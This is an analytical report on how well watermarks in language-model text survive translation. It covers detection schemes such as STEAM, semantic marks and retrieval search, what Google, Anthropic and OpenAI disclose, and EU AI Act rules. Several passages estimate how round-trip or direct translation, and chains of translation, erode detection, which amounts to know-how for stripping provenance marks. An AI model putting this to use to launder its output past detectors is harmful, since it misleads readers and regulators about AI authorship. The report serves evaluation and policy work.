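After a single round trip, the evidence suggests that a better translator helps a watermark survive by staying closer to the original, although it could also harm the watermark by finding new words for the same meaning. In Kopanov and Atanasova's study, the systems that kept the most word pairs after one trip through Bulgarian also kept the most meaning after ten. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with an actual watermark, SynGuard, which survived Google Translate much better than it survived the small open model. They argue that translation quality matters more than the language, which would explain why Japanese did less damage to SynthID-Text than French.

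Over longer chains, a system can preserve more of a text's meaning without preserving more of the words that carry the watermark. After ten trips through Bulgarian, one of the language models had kept slightly fewer of the original word pairs than Google Translate (49% compared with 51%), but its meaning score was much higher (0.559 compared with 0.331). The systems also ran with different amounts of randomness, so translation quality alone may not explain this difference.

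Current language models could therefore plausibly carry a text through several languages with its meaning mostly intact and its watermark too weak to detect. It is also plausible that they would translate so consistently that a third or fourth language would do little more harm than the first. Testing this would require sending watermarked and unmarked text through the same chain and having people check whether the meaning has changed.

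## Tests of detection methods meant to survive translation

The detectors in the experiments so far scored a text in the language in which they received it. A detector can also translate the text first. Mohamed and Gubri's STEAM does this because a watermark planted in English words is far easier to find in English than in Tamil. The person checking a text may not know which language the model first wrote it in, so STEAM tries several:

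1. Pick a candidate language from a pool of 133 and machine-translate the suspect text into it.
2. Count the green tokens in that version and compute a z-score against the baseline for unmarked text in that language.
3. Use the scores so far to pick the next candidate.
4. Stop after 20 translations and keep the highest z-score.

STEAM picks the first three candidate languages at random and the other 17 by Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser represents each language by 131 features of its grammar and sounds and predicts similar scores for similar languages, so a high score in Dutch makes German or English a likely next choice. STEAM doesn't change the watermark, so a provider could run it on texts already in circulation. Twenty translations are free with Google Translate and cost about 6 cents per text with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

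Translating back can recover a signal because it turns a direct translation into a round trip, which brings back some of the original words. STEAM therefore can't recover more of the signal than a round trip preserves. In the survival model, translating back raises the expected z-score of a 200-token text with a fixed green list from about 0.3 to 3.1.

### What STEAM detected

Mohamed and Gubri had Aya-23 8B write watermarked English texts, which Google Translate put into the same 17 languages as in their other experiments. They then repeated the test under two harder conditions:

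| Test | AUC | TPR@1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One translation, 17 languages | 0.967–0.982 | 0.46–0.66 |
| One translation, with the original language missing from the pool, 10 languages | 0.960–0.974 | 0.32–0.59 |
| Two translations in a row, 9 combinations | 0.833–0.938 | 0.16–0.40 |

After one translation, the AUC of plain KGW was only 0.575–0.767. STEAM nearly closed the gap between languages. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised the share of marked Tamil texts detected from 8% to 50%, and average detection was as good for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. STEAM still missed at least a third of marked texts in every language.

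The choice of translator made little difference to detection. Mohamed and Gubri used Google Translate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4o-mini both to translate the text and in the detector, testing all nine pairings. The AUC stayed above 0.94 in every pairing, and using the same system for both roles gave no consistent advantage.

After a second translation, the average AUC fell to 0.884 and TPR@1% fell to about 0.28, half the rate after one translation. If we assume bell curves of equal width, the gap between marked and unmarked scores shrank from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.7, so about 60% of the signal left after the first translation survived the second. The detector also translates the text, which adds a third step and makes this one of the few tests of a watermark over a real chain of languages. Mohamed and Gubri expect such chains to have limited practical impact because they lower the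 quality of the text. That argument is weaker when language models do the translating, because Kopanov and Atanasova found that little meaning is then lost by adding a second language.

Longer texts were harder to detect, the opposite of what theory predicts. With Aya, TPR@1% averaged 80% for the shortest third of texts and 33% for the longest third. A small error in a language's baseline could cause this. If unmarked text in some language has 28% green tokens and the baseline is 25%, the error adds about 1 to the z-score of a 200-token text and 2 to that of an 800-token text. A search for the highest score will tend to select languages with such errors, and the inflated scores of long unmarked texts will raise the threshold.

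### The price of twenty tries

Every extra language a detector tests gives an unmarked text another chance to score high by luck. In a single test, a threshold of z = 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. A detector that kept this threshold but took the best of 20 independent scores would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of unmarked texts. Holding the overall rate at 1% requires a false positive rate of about 0.05% per test, or a threshold near z = 3.29.

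The table applies this to the 200-token example, after a translator has put the text into another language and the detector has translated it back:

| Languages tried | Threshold for a 1% overall rate | Detected, fixed list | Detected, window of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.33 | 78% | 26% |
| 5 | 2.88 | 59% | 12% |
| 20 | 3.29 | 43% | 6% |
| 133 | 3.79 | 25% | 2% |

Trying 20 languages therefore weakens detection about as much as halving the length of the text. The 20 scores aren't fully independent, because every version comes from the same text, and for random candidates this would allow a threshold somewhat below 3.29. But STEAM searches for languages with high scores, which calls for a higher threshold. Its best score can't exceed the best across all 133 languages, so a threshold of 3.79 would be safe as long as the baselines are accurate. A provider whose model writes mostly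 in five languages would do better to try only those.

*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, since its detector scans a text several times in different ways. It applies the standard Bonferroni correction, multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of scans, which controls false positives even when the scans are correlated. Mohamed and Gubri instead report detection at a measured false positive rate of 1%, which also accounts for the search if the unmarked texts went through it too.

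The STEAM paper does not specify whether marked and unmarked texts both got the best of 20 scores. If marked texts did and unmarked texts got only one score, a marked text would win 20 times out of 21 even without a watermark, for an AUC of 0.95. This advantage can't explain all of STEAM's results, because luck alone would give a TPR@1% of only 18%, and a second translation would not have lowered the AUC.

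In one test, Mohamed and Gubri say they removed from the pool the language in which the model had written the text. The detector could no longer translate a text originally written in English back into English, yet the AUC stayed at 0.96 or above with Aya, and TPR@1% averaged 0.45 (compared with 0.57 for the full pool, on a slightly different set of languages). They suggest that similar languages are enough to recover the watermark. It is hard to see how, since direct translation destroys nearly all of an English watermark and a second translation into, say, Dutch would not restore the English words.

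The STEAM paper's limitations section is more cautious than these results, describing STEAM as only comparable to existing methods on unsupported languages. Those methods had AUCs of 0.69–0.81 in the same test. STEAM clearly failed only with LLaMA-3.2 1B on Arabic, where its AUC was 0.670, below X-KGW's 0.704. As with plain KGW, the obvious check is to run the whole search with several wrong keys, which nobody has done yet. For now, the idea behind STEAM looks sound, but its AUCs are probably too high.

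### Text that has already returned to its first language

STEAM is unlikely to help with round trips. When someone translates an English text into French and back, the resulting English text already contains whatever remains of the watermark. Translating it into other languages removes the surviving words, so the best candidate is the untranslated English text. Searching other languages then adds no signal but still raises the threshold. In the table above, going from one language to 20 would cut detection from 78% to 43% with a fixed list.

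If the detector put the text through further round trips of translation, the translator would be at least as likely to replace original words that had survived as to restore lost ones, because it has no information about the original words beyond what is in the text. All of Mohamed and Gubri's translated texts ended in a language other than the original, so they provide no evidence either way.

### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

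A watermark that depends on meaning might be detectable without the original words. SemStamp, for example, accepts only sentences whose meaning falls in a valid region. As *PMark* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, a few random planes divide the space of sentence embeddings into regions, and the key and the previous sentence determine which regions are valid. The detector counts valid sentences much as KGW's detector counts green tokens.

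Translation can move a sentence's embedding across a plane even when it preserves the meaning. If the translated sentence's embedding has a similarity of 0.85 to the original, a random plane separates the two about 18% of the time. With three planes, the sentence stays in its region with probability 0.82³, or about 56%. SemStamp also needs the previous sentence to stay in its region, which lowers the share of intact evidence to about 31%. The survival model gave almost the same figures for single words.

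A text also has far fewer sentences than words. Suppose a 200-token text has ten sentences, all valid, and a quarter of the regions are valid. The z-score starts at 5.5 and falls to about 1.7 after translation, so the detector would catch roughly 27% of such texts at a 1% false positive rate. A translation that kept the similarity at 0.95 would raise this to about 71%. If the scheme didn't depend on the previous sentence, the rates would be 77% and 95%. The real SemStamp should do somewhat better than these estimates, because it rejects sentences that fall close to a boundary.

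Several recent schemes remove that dependence. *SAMark* (2026) argues that the dependence makes earlier marks vulnerable whenever an editor reorders, splits or merges sentences. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) handles splits and merges by having the detector try several ways of dividing up the text. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) uses a single secret direction in the space of meanings. It generates 64 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that moves the sum of the sentence embeddings furthest in that direction. Shuffling whole sentences leaves the score unchanged because a sum doesn't depend on order. Across unedited text and four kinds of paraphrase, SemField's average TPR@1% was 88–90%, compared with 78–82% for the best of 12 other schemes.

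The main tests of SemField, AliMark and SAMark used paraphrases and rearranged sentences, not translations. Two other schemes, DenMark and PMark, were tested on text translated into another language and back. DenMark, which is designed for diffusion language models, divides the output into blocks of tokens and steers the meaning of each block in secret directions. Ma and colleagues translated marked English text from LLaDA-8B into Chinese and back, and the detector identified about 95% of it at a 1% false positive rate. Huo and colleagues tested PMark by using Llama-3.1-8B to translate English text into Spanish and back. PMark also did well, though they describe this test as biased and unstable in some cases.

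DenMark's 95% is among the best round-trip results for any watermark, but it comes from the scheme's developers, and later tests have not always confirmed such results. *SimMark* (2025), which marks the similarity between neighbouring sentences, reports better resistance to paraphrase than earlier schemes. Huo and colleagues then found that its detector caught only 16–23% of texts after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them, while PMark caught at least 92% in the same tests. However, *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) reports that DIPPER, a stronger paraphraser, defeated PMark in about 40% of attempts.

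Direct translation adds another difficulty, because the detector has to give a French sentence nearly the same embedding as its English original. The embedding model that Gumma and colleagues used was built for English. The generator and detector could both use a multilingual model instead, or the detector could first translate the text back into English, as STEAM does. None of these papers reports a test of either approach.

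Meaning-based marks also have costs that matter for everyday use:

- **Speed.** Huo and colleagues found that SemStamp generates about 1,700 tokens for every sentence in the final text. Its successor k-SemStamp is much cheaper, but in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) it still took about twelve times as long as a token-level scheme.
- **False positives by topic.** Under SemField's formula, texts with similar meanings get similar scores for a given key. If one honest essay on a set topic scores high by chance, other essays on that topic probably will too, so a teacher could see a whole cluster of false alarms.
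- **Marking translations.** When a model translates a document, the source fixes the meaning of each sentence, and few faithful versions land in different regions. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) finds SemStamp weak on such text even before anyone edits it.

### Searching stored copies

A provider can detect its own text without a watermark by searching its stored outputs for the original. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, using databases of 15 million machine-written passages. They rewrote 2,000 passages with DIPPER, a paraphraser they had built, and searched for the most similar stored text. At a 1% false positive rate, the search found 97.3% of rewritten passages in the style of Project Gutenberg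 books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. In a smaller test on answers from GPT2-XL, it found 97.8% after the heaviest rewriting, while a KGW watermark detector found 55.8%.

Krishna and colleagues tested retrieval only on English paraphrases, and there seems to be no published test of it on translated text. Their results suggest that it would work well for round-trip translation. The better of their two search methods, BM25, scores texts by the words they share, regardless of order, and gives rare words more weight. The names and technical terms that tend to survive a round trip carry little watermark, but they are useful for finding a stored copy.

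BM25 would fail on a direct translation into French, which shares few words with the English original. The provider would have to translate the suspect text back into English or search by meaning with a multilingual embedding model. Even within English, searching by meaning found only 75% of heavily rewritten GPT2-XL answers, while BM25 found 95%. Long chains of translations could also be a problem. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of such searches by 75% in one experiment, although a good translator may change the text less than a paraphraser does.

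The size of the database is a bigger problem for accuracy than for storage. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would take up only 5 terabytes a month. But comparing a text with every entry in a database is another case of multiple testing, since a larger database is more likely to contain something similar by chance. When the database grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, the detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book-style passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia-style ones. If each further 15-fold increase lowered the rates by the same number of percentage points, they would fall to roughly 95% and 63% with a database of 2 billion texts, about a month of ChatGPT sessions at the time. Limiting the search to a period, such as the weeks when students were working on an assignment, would help. Short texts would remain difficult, because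 the search found fewer than a quarter of rewritten passages when given only 20 words.

Privacy is harder to fix. Krishna and colleagues suggest offering the search only to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of queries, and never showing the matching text, so that the answers reveal less about other people's requests. Hiding the matching text protects users but gives up one of the method's main advantages, that a person could compare the two texts and judge whether one is a translation of the other. Deletion requests create another conflict, since erasing a user's conversation also erases the evidence, unless the law lets the provider keep it.

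A match also doesn't prove that the model was the author. Models sometimes reproduce famous texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, so Krishna and colleagues propose searching the training data too. Translation can also mislead, as it can with watermarks. If someone asks a chatbot to translate an essay they wrote, the provider stores the translation, and a later search will find an exact match. The provider could tell the difference by storing the user's request with the answer, but it would then be keeping the user's writing too.

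## What providers report about watermarks in use

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, and the researchers chose the watermark's settings. The watermarks people are likely to encounter are the ones in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Their makers know how these systems behave on real traffic, but have published only part of what they know.

### Google and Gemini

Google's researchers reported a live trial of SynthID-Text when they published it in 2024. According to Anthropic's summary, Google gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users, compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unmarked answers, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who saw marked and unmarked answers side by side noticed no difference in quality.

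This is good evidence that a watermark can be used in a large product without making the answers worse. It is not evidence about translation, because users rated the text as Gemini delivered it.

Google agreed to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2026. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) promotes SynthID as a shared tool and names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the partners. Massin also warns that overlapping labels could confuse the public, but doesn't discuss how rewriting or translation affects a text watermark. Han and colleagues still provide the most direct figures on SynthID-Text after translation, but they used a far smaller model than Gemini, so Gemini's results could be quite different.

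### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with its own version of SynthID-Text. It does this worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation. It covers Anthropic's own products and the versions of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer through their cloud services.

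The August announcement mainly concerned future models. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market, and Anthropic seems to have done most of this work shortly before the deadline. Its model table has separate columns for text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks through cloud partners, and signed metadata on files. In a version from before 10 November, Anthropic ticked only one column for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. By 3 December, it had ticked all three for these models and added the much older Opus 3 to the table. Six of the older models still may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes certain generation settings.

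Anthropic gives no detection rates, but it says the watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements, code and text that Claude has only proofread. It expects some of the watermark to survive light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. On its help page, Anthropic lists translation as one reason text from Claude might have no detectable mark.

These statements agree with the experiments on direct translation. Anthropic also says it is arguable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That seems fair if a person has rewritten an essay in their own words, but it is less convincing for a machine translation, which keeps the essay's argument, examples and order. Most readers of the translation would still want to know that an AI had written the essay.

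### OpenAI and ChatGPT

In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described OpenAI's watermarking as mostly for images and audio. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes OpenAI's three-part plan. Eligible EU users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would start to receive watermarked text over the following weeks. Developers anywhere who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could switch the watermark on for some models. Approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector. A rollout on that schedule would have finished before 2 December, but it is unclear whether OpenAI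 met the deadline in full. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't named the models or explained which output is eligible.

OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain. It was designed to solve a problem with key-driven sampling: if the key fully determines each choice, the model gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. TextGrain leaves some of the choice to chance. For each token, it works roughly as follows:

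1. Use the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random numbers. The table has one row for each block and several columns.
2. Use the key to pick a column.
3. Make blocks with high numbers in that column more likely and the others less likely. A setting limits how much of the token's entropy this can use up.
4. Draw the token from the adjusted probabilities, using fresh random numbers that have nothing to do with the key.

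Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 40% and "grey" 60%. One column might raise "overcast" to 65% and another might lower it to 15%. If the key picks each column half the time, "overcast" still averages 40%, so the watermark doesn't favour either word overall. These adjustments would reduce the entropy of the choice by about a fifth on average. The detector rebuilds the table, looks up the number for each token's block, and tests whether the numbers are higher than expected by chance.

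Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyze how this affects detection when somebody edits the text. Like the survival model, their analysis treats each token that has lost its link to the key as noise. They assume that as the text length n grows, the surviving share of marked tokens shrinks as n^(−p) and the model's freedom of choice (1 minus the probability of the most likely token) shrinks as n^(−q). A Gumbel watermark is then detectable in long texts if 2p + q < 1, but textGrain requires 2p + 2q < 1.

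If the model's wording stays free, q is zero and the two limits are the same, but they differ when the wording is predictable. With q = 0.2 and a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, about 2.5% of the marked tokens would have to survive under the Gumbel scheme and about 6% under textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that with a fixed number of columns, which is textGrain's default, a better detector couldn't lower this limit, which OpenAI's simple method of adding up the scores already reaches.

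### What OpenAI's figures imply for translation

Rijo reports OpenAI's detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. For text about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". The 17% in Rijo's headline is the detection rate after a quarter of the words had changed, but no passage length is given for it.

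Rijo also writes that the pattern mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. But the reported rates concern length, subject and changed words, and it is unclear whether OpenAI tested translation or any language other than English. A rough estimate is still possible from these figures, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

An 80% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an expected z-score of about 3.2. The 200-token example in the theoretical calculations started at 5.66, and Han and colleagues' detector made no errors on 200-token texts before translation. ChatGPT's watermark therefore seems weaker at the start than those researchers usually translate, so translation has to weaken it less to make it undetectable. Doubling the passage length should have raised the detection rate to about 98%, but the measured rate was 95%, which suggests that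 the model has little freedom in some passages, however long they are.

A detection rate of 17% corresponds to a z-score of about 1.4. Changing a quarter of the words therefore left 43% of the signal if the passages had 200 tokens, or 35% if they had 400. In the survival model, a watermark that hashes the two preceding tokens would keep 0.75³, or 42%, of its signal, and one that hashes three would keep 32%. OpenAI's result is close to what a scheme with a short window would produce, so it can be explained without assuming that textGrain is unusually fragile.

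Under the same model, a round trip that preserves 55% of tokens would leave about 17% of the signal with a window of two, and the detector would catch around 4% of 200-token passages. If textGrain's signal survived as well as the word pairs did in Kopanov and Atanasova's round trips through Bulgarian, the detector would catch 14–38% of passages at 200 tokens and 23–58% at 400. Many of those pairs were probably stock phrases, which would make these figures too high. After a direct translation, the detection rate should be close to the 1% expected by chance.

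### An outside comparison

OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, provide a partial check. They work at Meta and were testing a watermark of their own, so they are competitors and not neutral referees. They ran all the schemes on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, with settings that gave equally varied answers, and measured detection of unedited 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

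| Watermark | Ordinary generation | With speculative decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, using its own method for speculative decoding | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens. The large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. In Meta's tests, the large model supplied about a third of the tokens in the text this way. These replacement tokens are hard to watermark with the same key, and most schemes either lose the signal there or accept fewer of the drafted tokens. TextGrain's method keeps more of the signal but produces 5% fewer tokens per round.

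The results are consistent with OpenAI's claim, but they indicate a much stronger signal than OpenAI measured in its own tests. A detector that catches 89% of texts at a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 98% at 1%, compared with OpenAI's 80%. OpenAI's models may be more predictable than Qwen3.5-9B, the company may have chosen a weaker setting, or psychology may allow less choice of wording than the questions Meta used. Speculative decoding could also explain some of the difference.

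The translation experiments ran the published schemes on open models. In a commercial model, a watermark can lose much of its strength through a provider's engineering decisions that are unrelated to its design, and outsiders can't see those decisions. Han and colleagues' results for SynthID-Text may therefore be too optimistic for Gemini or Claude, even though both use the same basic method.

### When the translator adds its own mark

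Because Claude marks its translations too, its detector can find a mark in a text whose original Claude had nothing to do with. Some likely results are:

| Original text | Translator | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essay that a person wrote in Polish | Claude | Claude's mark |
| ChatGPT answer with textGrain | Claude | Claude's mark, and no sign of OpenAI's |
| Claude answer | Claude | Claude's mark |
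| Claude answer | Translator without a watermark | No mark |

Claude's detector cannot distinguish the first three cases. Anthropic therefore warns that Claude may not be the original author of a marked text, because people also use it to proofread, translate and summarise. In a chain of translations, a detector will usually find the mark of the last watermarked model that handled the text, because each new model replaces the words that carried the previous model's mark.

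Claude's watermark is probably weaker in a translation than in an original essay, because the source text limits Claude's choice of words.

Even a weaker mark could cause trouble for people who write in one language and submit work in another. Suppose 1,000 students each write an essay in Polish, and half of them have a watermarked assistant translate it into English. With a detection rate of 80%, the detector would flag 400 of those 500 essays, and about five of the others by chance. The detector would correctly identify the watermark in the 400, but a teacher who concluded that an AI had written any of the flagged essays would be wrong, and a stricter threshold would not fix this.

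TextGrain acts on each word as the model generates it, so a translation by ChatGPT in the EU should also carry OpenAI's mark. But the mark is off by default for API customers, so a translation app that uses one of OpenAI's models may add no mark. ChatGPT translations made outside the EU may also lack one. If OpenAI's detector finds nothing in a French text, a translator may have destroyed the watermark, or the text may never have had one. Abu-Fadel notes that a positive result doesn't establish who wrote a text or how much a person edited it.

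### Who can run the detectors

The results in that table are predictions, because very few people can test them. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service soon. By December the service was in private preview, and Anthropic was offering it to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own output. OpenAI decides case by case who can use its detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the user or the prompt. OpenAI, quoted by Rijo, keeps the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

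Both companies are more open about other kinds of file. Anyone can check whether a file has a signed note from Claude. OpenAI's public verification tool has covered images since May 2026 and audio since July, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Caution with a text detector is justified because a teacher or employer could easily treat its result as proof. The restrictions also mean that the public has to rely on figures from tests that the providers designed. OpenAI's rates describe its own system at realistic text lengths, which no laboratory study can do, but OpenAI chose the subjects and the edits. It is also unclear which languages OpenAI used to set the 1% target. A threshold that suits English can wrongly flag many more texts in another language, as Al Ghanim and colleagues found with Chinese.

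OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source and to add details to its technical report. Researchers could then translate textGrain output from open models and measure how much of the watermark survives, although they still wouldn't know how strong a setting ChatGPT uses. Sander and colleagues describe a way to let the public run detection. TextSeal2 combines two keys, and a provider could publish one so that anyone could run a weaker test, while keeping the other for full checks. Outsiders could then measure how well a deployed watermark survives across languages and translation chains. However, anyone trying to remove the public part of the signal could use the same test to check whether they had succeeded, and the test would have even less signal to detect after a translation.

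## What provenance rules and standards require of text

None of the three providers has published a detection rate for translated text, and EU law doesn't clearly require any particular rate. Article 50(2) of the AI Act led most of them to watermark text. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable form and to make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

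As worded, the limit applies only to the second part. A provider therefore can't use the fragility of text watermarks as a reason to leave text unmarked, but it can argue that its mark doesn't have to survive a change that no available mark survives.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers have to use solutions that they could implement with current technology, and feasibility doesn't depend on the individual company's resources. The state of the art means methods accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Marks based on sentence meaning, such as PMark and DenMark, are known mainly from their developers' own tests, so a provider probably doesn't have to adopt them yet. It is less clear whether a provider can leave out STEAM, which only adds ordinary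 machine translation to an existing detector. Providers also have to keep up as the technology matures, so they may have to adopt methods by 2028 that they could justify leaving out in 2026.

The rule applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, and it covers open-source systems. It doesn't directly cover a model that someone publishes without building a system around it. The Commission only encourages the makers of such models to build marking into them, so someone who runs a downloaded translation model at home may get unmarked text even though no company broke the rule.

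### What the Code of Practice requires for plain text

Providers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues chaired the working groups that wrote it. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally assessed the Code as adequate for this purpose. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, however. Companies that don't sign should still compare their measures with the Code's, so the Code is likely to influence what regulators expect of everyone.

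The number of marks a signatory has to add depends on the type of output:

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Longer text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes |
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |

One layer is enough for free-form text because plain characters can't carry metadata. The same article can count as free-form text or as text in a container. Bontcheva and colleagues list HTML files as an example of text in a container, but text shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

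The Code sets the threshold at 200 tokens because it considers current watermarks to have at least a basic level of reliability at that length, and its drafters expect the threshold to fall. In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words. The Code doesn't specify a tokenizer, though, and a text reaches the threshold in fewer words if its language uses several tokens per word. At five tokens per word, a Tamil text would reach it after 40 words. Those 200 tokens would also be harder to watermark than 200 English ones, because once a model has written the first fragment of a word, it has little choice about the rest.

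The Code applies its quality requirements to all of a provider's marks together, so an image can still pass because of its watermark after someone strips its metadata. Plain text relies on a single mark, so it has no backup if translation destroys that mark.

The Code generally requires free public access to detectors. But because results from detectors of watermarks in free-form text may be misleading, providers may limit access to these to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become standard. Every result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, but it doesn't have to include a warning that translation could have removed a mark.

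A provider may also log its output and search the log for a match, which is the retrieval method that Krishna and colleagues tested. Under the Code, logging is optional and isn't sufficient alone. A signatory that keeps logs may store only the output, must give users control over what it keeps, and must delete the data once it has served its purpose. The signatory therefore can't store the user's request with the answer, even though the request could show that a logged text was only a translation of the user's own writing.

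### "Translation cycles"

Measure 3.3 of the Code lists the typical processing that marks should withstand. For text, the list includes swapping words, inserting and deleting characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles". Signatories also have to assess deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove or forge a mark.

The Code doesn't define a translation cycle. The natural reading is a round trip, since a cycle returns to where it began, and a chain that ends in the original language would probably count too. It is less clear whether a one-way translation counts. One-way translation is more common than a round trip and usually does more damage, so it would be odd to protect a watermark against English–French–English but not against English–French. The list is also introduced with "include" and ends with "etc", so it can cover operations it doesn't name. However, a company facing a fine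 could reasonably reply that the drafters knew the word "translation" and chose a narrower term.

Measure 3.3 sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must maintain the "intended performance levels", again only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. The rough estimate for ChatGPT's watermark was that a detector would catch 4% to 38% of 200-token passages after round-trip translation, and the Code does not specify whether either rate would be acceptable.

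Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice. They have to test before launch and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions, and use the same error measures for altered and unaltered text. A signatory should therefore have measured its detection rate after translation cycles. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the signatory doesn't have to publish it.

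The tests could also miss differences between languages. Bontcheva and colleagues require accuracy figures for content that varies in length, size, diversity and semantics. "Diversity" may include language, but a provider could read it as a variety of topics in English. A test done only in English could overlook problems like Unigram's high false positive rate on Chinese.

### The exemption for translations

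Article 50(2) doesn't apply to AI systems that assist with standard editing, or to systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission's guidelines list "AI-generated translations of text" as an example, along with spellchecking and minor stylistic polishing. Summaries and paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text need a mark. If a chatbot can both write and translate, the exemption covers only its translations.

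The exemption makes sense for human writing. If a machine translates a Polish novel into English, the novelist is still the author, and an "AI-generated" mark would mislead readers about who wrote the story. But when an AI wrote the original, the same exemption removes a mark that readers might want. The translation system usually can't detect whether a human or an AI wrote the text it receives.

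The guidelines classify changes by their effect on meaning, but nearly all current watermarks depend on the exact words. A heavy paraphrase within English may keep some of the original tokens, and the provider of the paraphrasing tool has to mark the result anyway. A faithful translation into French replaces almost all the tokens and needs no new mark. Faithful translation, which the law treats as a minor change, is therefore more likely than heavy paraphrase to produce AI text with no mark.

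A translation can also stop being faithful. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether a change affects "meaning, style or intent", and repeated translation can affect all three. In the BBC News experiment, hedges such as "perhaps" became rarer over 12 round trips, which made claims sound more certain. It would be hard to call this a minor edit, but each service in the chain handles only one step, which may well qualify for the exemption on its own.

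The Code protects only metadata when a text is translated. Under Measure 1.2, signatories make their best efforts to keep existing metadata when their systems transform content, as far as this is feasible and open standards allow them to recognise it. Signatories also forbid users to deliberately remove or tamper with metadata. Neither commitment mentions watermarks. A translation service that receives a signed Word document should therefore try to preserve the record that an AI wrote it, but has no such duty if the user pastes in the same text without the file.

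A broader commitment in Measure 1.2 bars signatories from offering or advertising tools whose purpose is to circumvent any machine-readable marking, which would include a watermark. That should cover a signatory that sold a chain of translations as a watermark remover. It wouldn't cover an ordinary translation tool, which removes marks only as a side effect.

### Who is responsible when a mark disappears

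In a hypothetical case, a chatbot writes a 600-word English article about a town council's plan for a new road. The chatbot's provider, a signatory to the Code, watermarks the text. An editor translates the article into French with a separate service and publishes it on a local news site. A researcher then runs the French text through the provider's detector, which detects no watermark.

One can reasonably argue that the provider is in breach. Article 50(2) exists so that people, including the site's French readers, can recognise AI-generated content. If a translation doesn't substantially change a text, as the guidelines assume, the French article is still the content that the provider had to make detectable. The provider could have had its detector translate the text back into English before scoring it, at very little cost.

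The provider has a better defence, at least for now. It marked the text that its system produced, and someone else's system then replaced the words. A direct translation may not count as a "translation cycle". No watermark in commercial use has been shown to survive one reliably, and even STEAM missed at least a third of marked texts in every language, so a regulator would find it hard to call such robustness accepted good practice. The provider's position would be much weaker if it had never tested what translation does to its watermark, because that test was plainly feasible.

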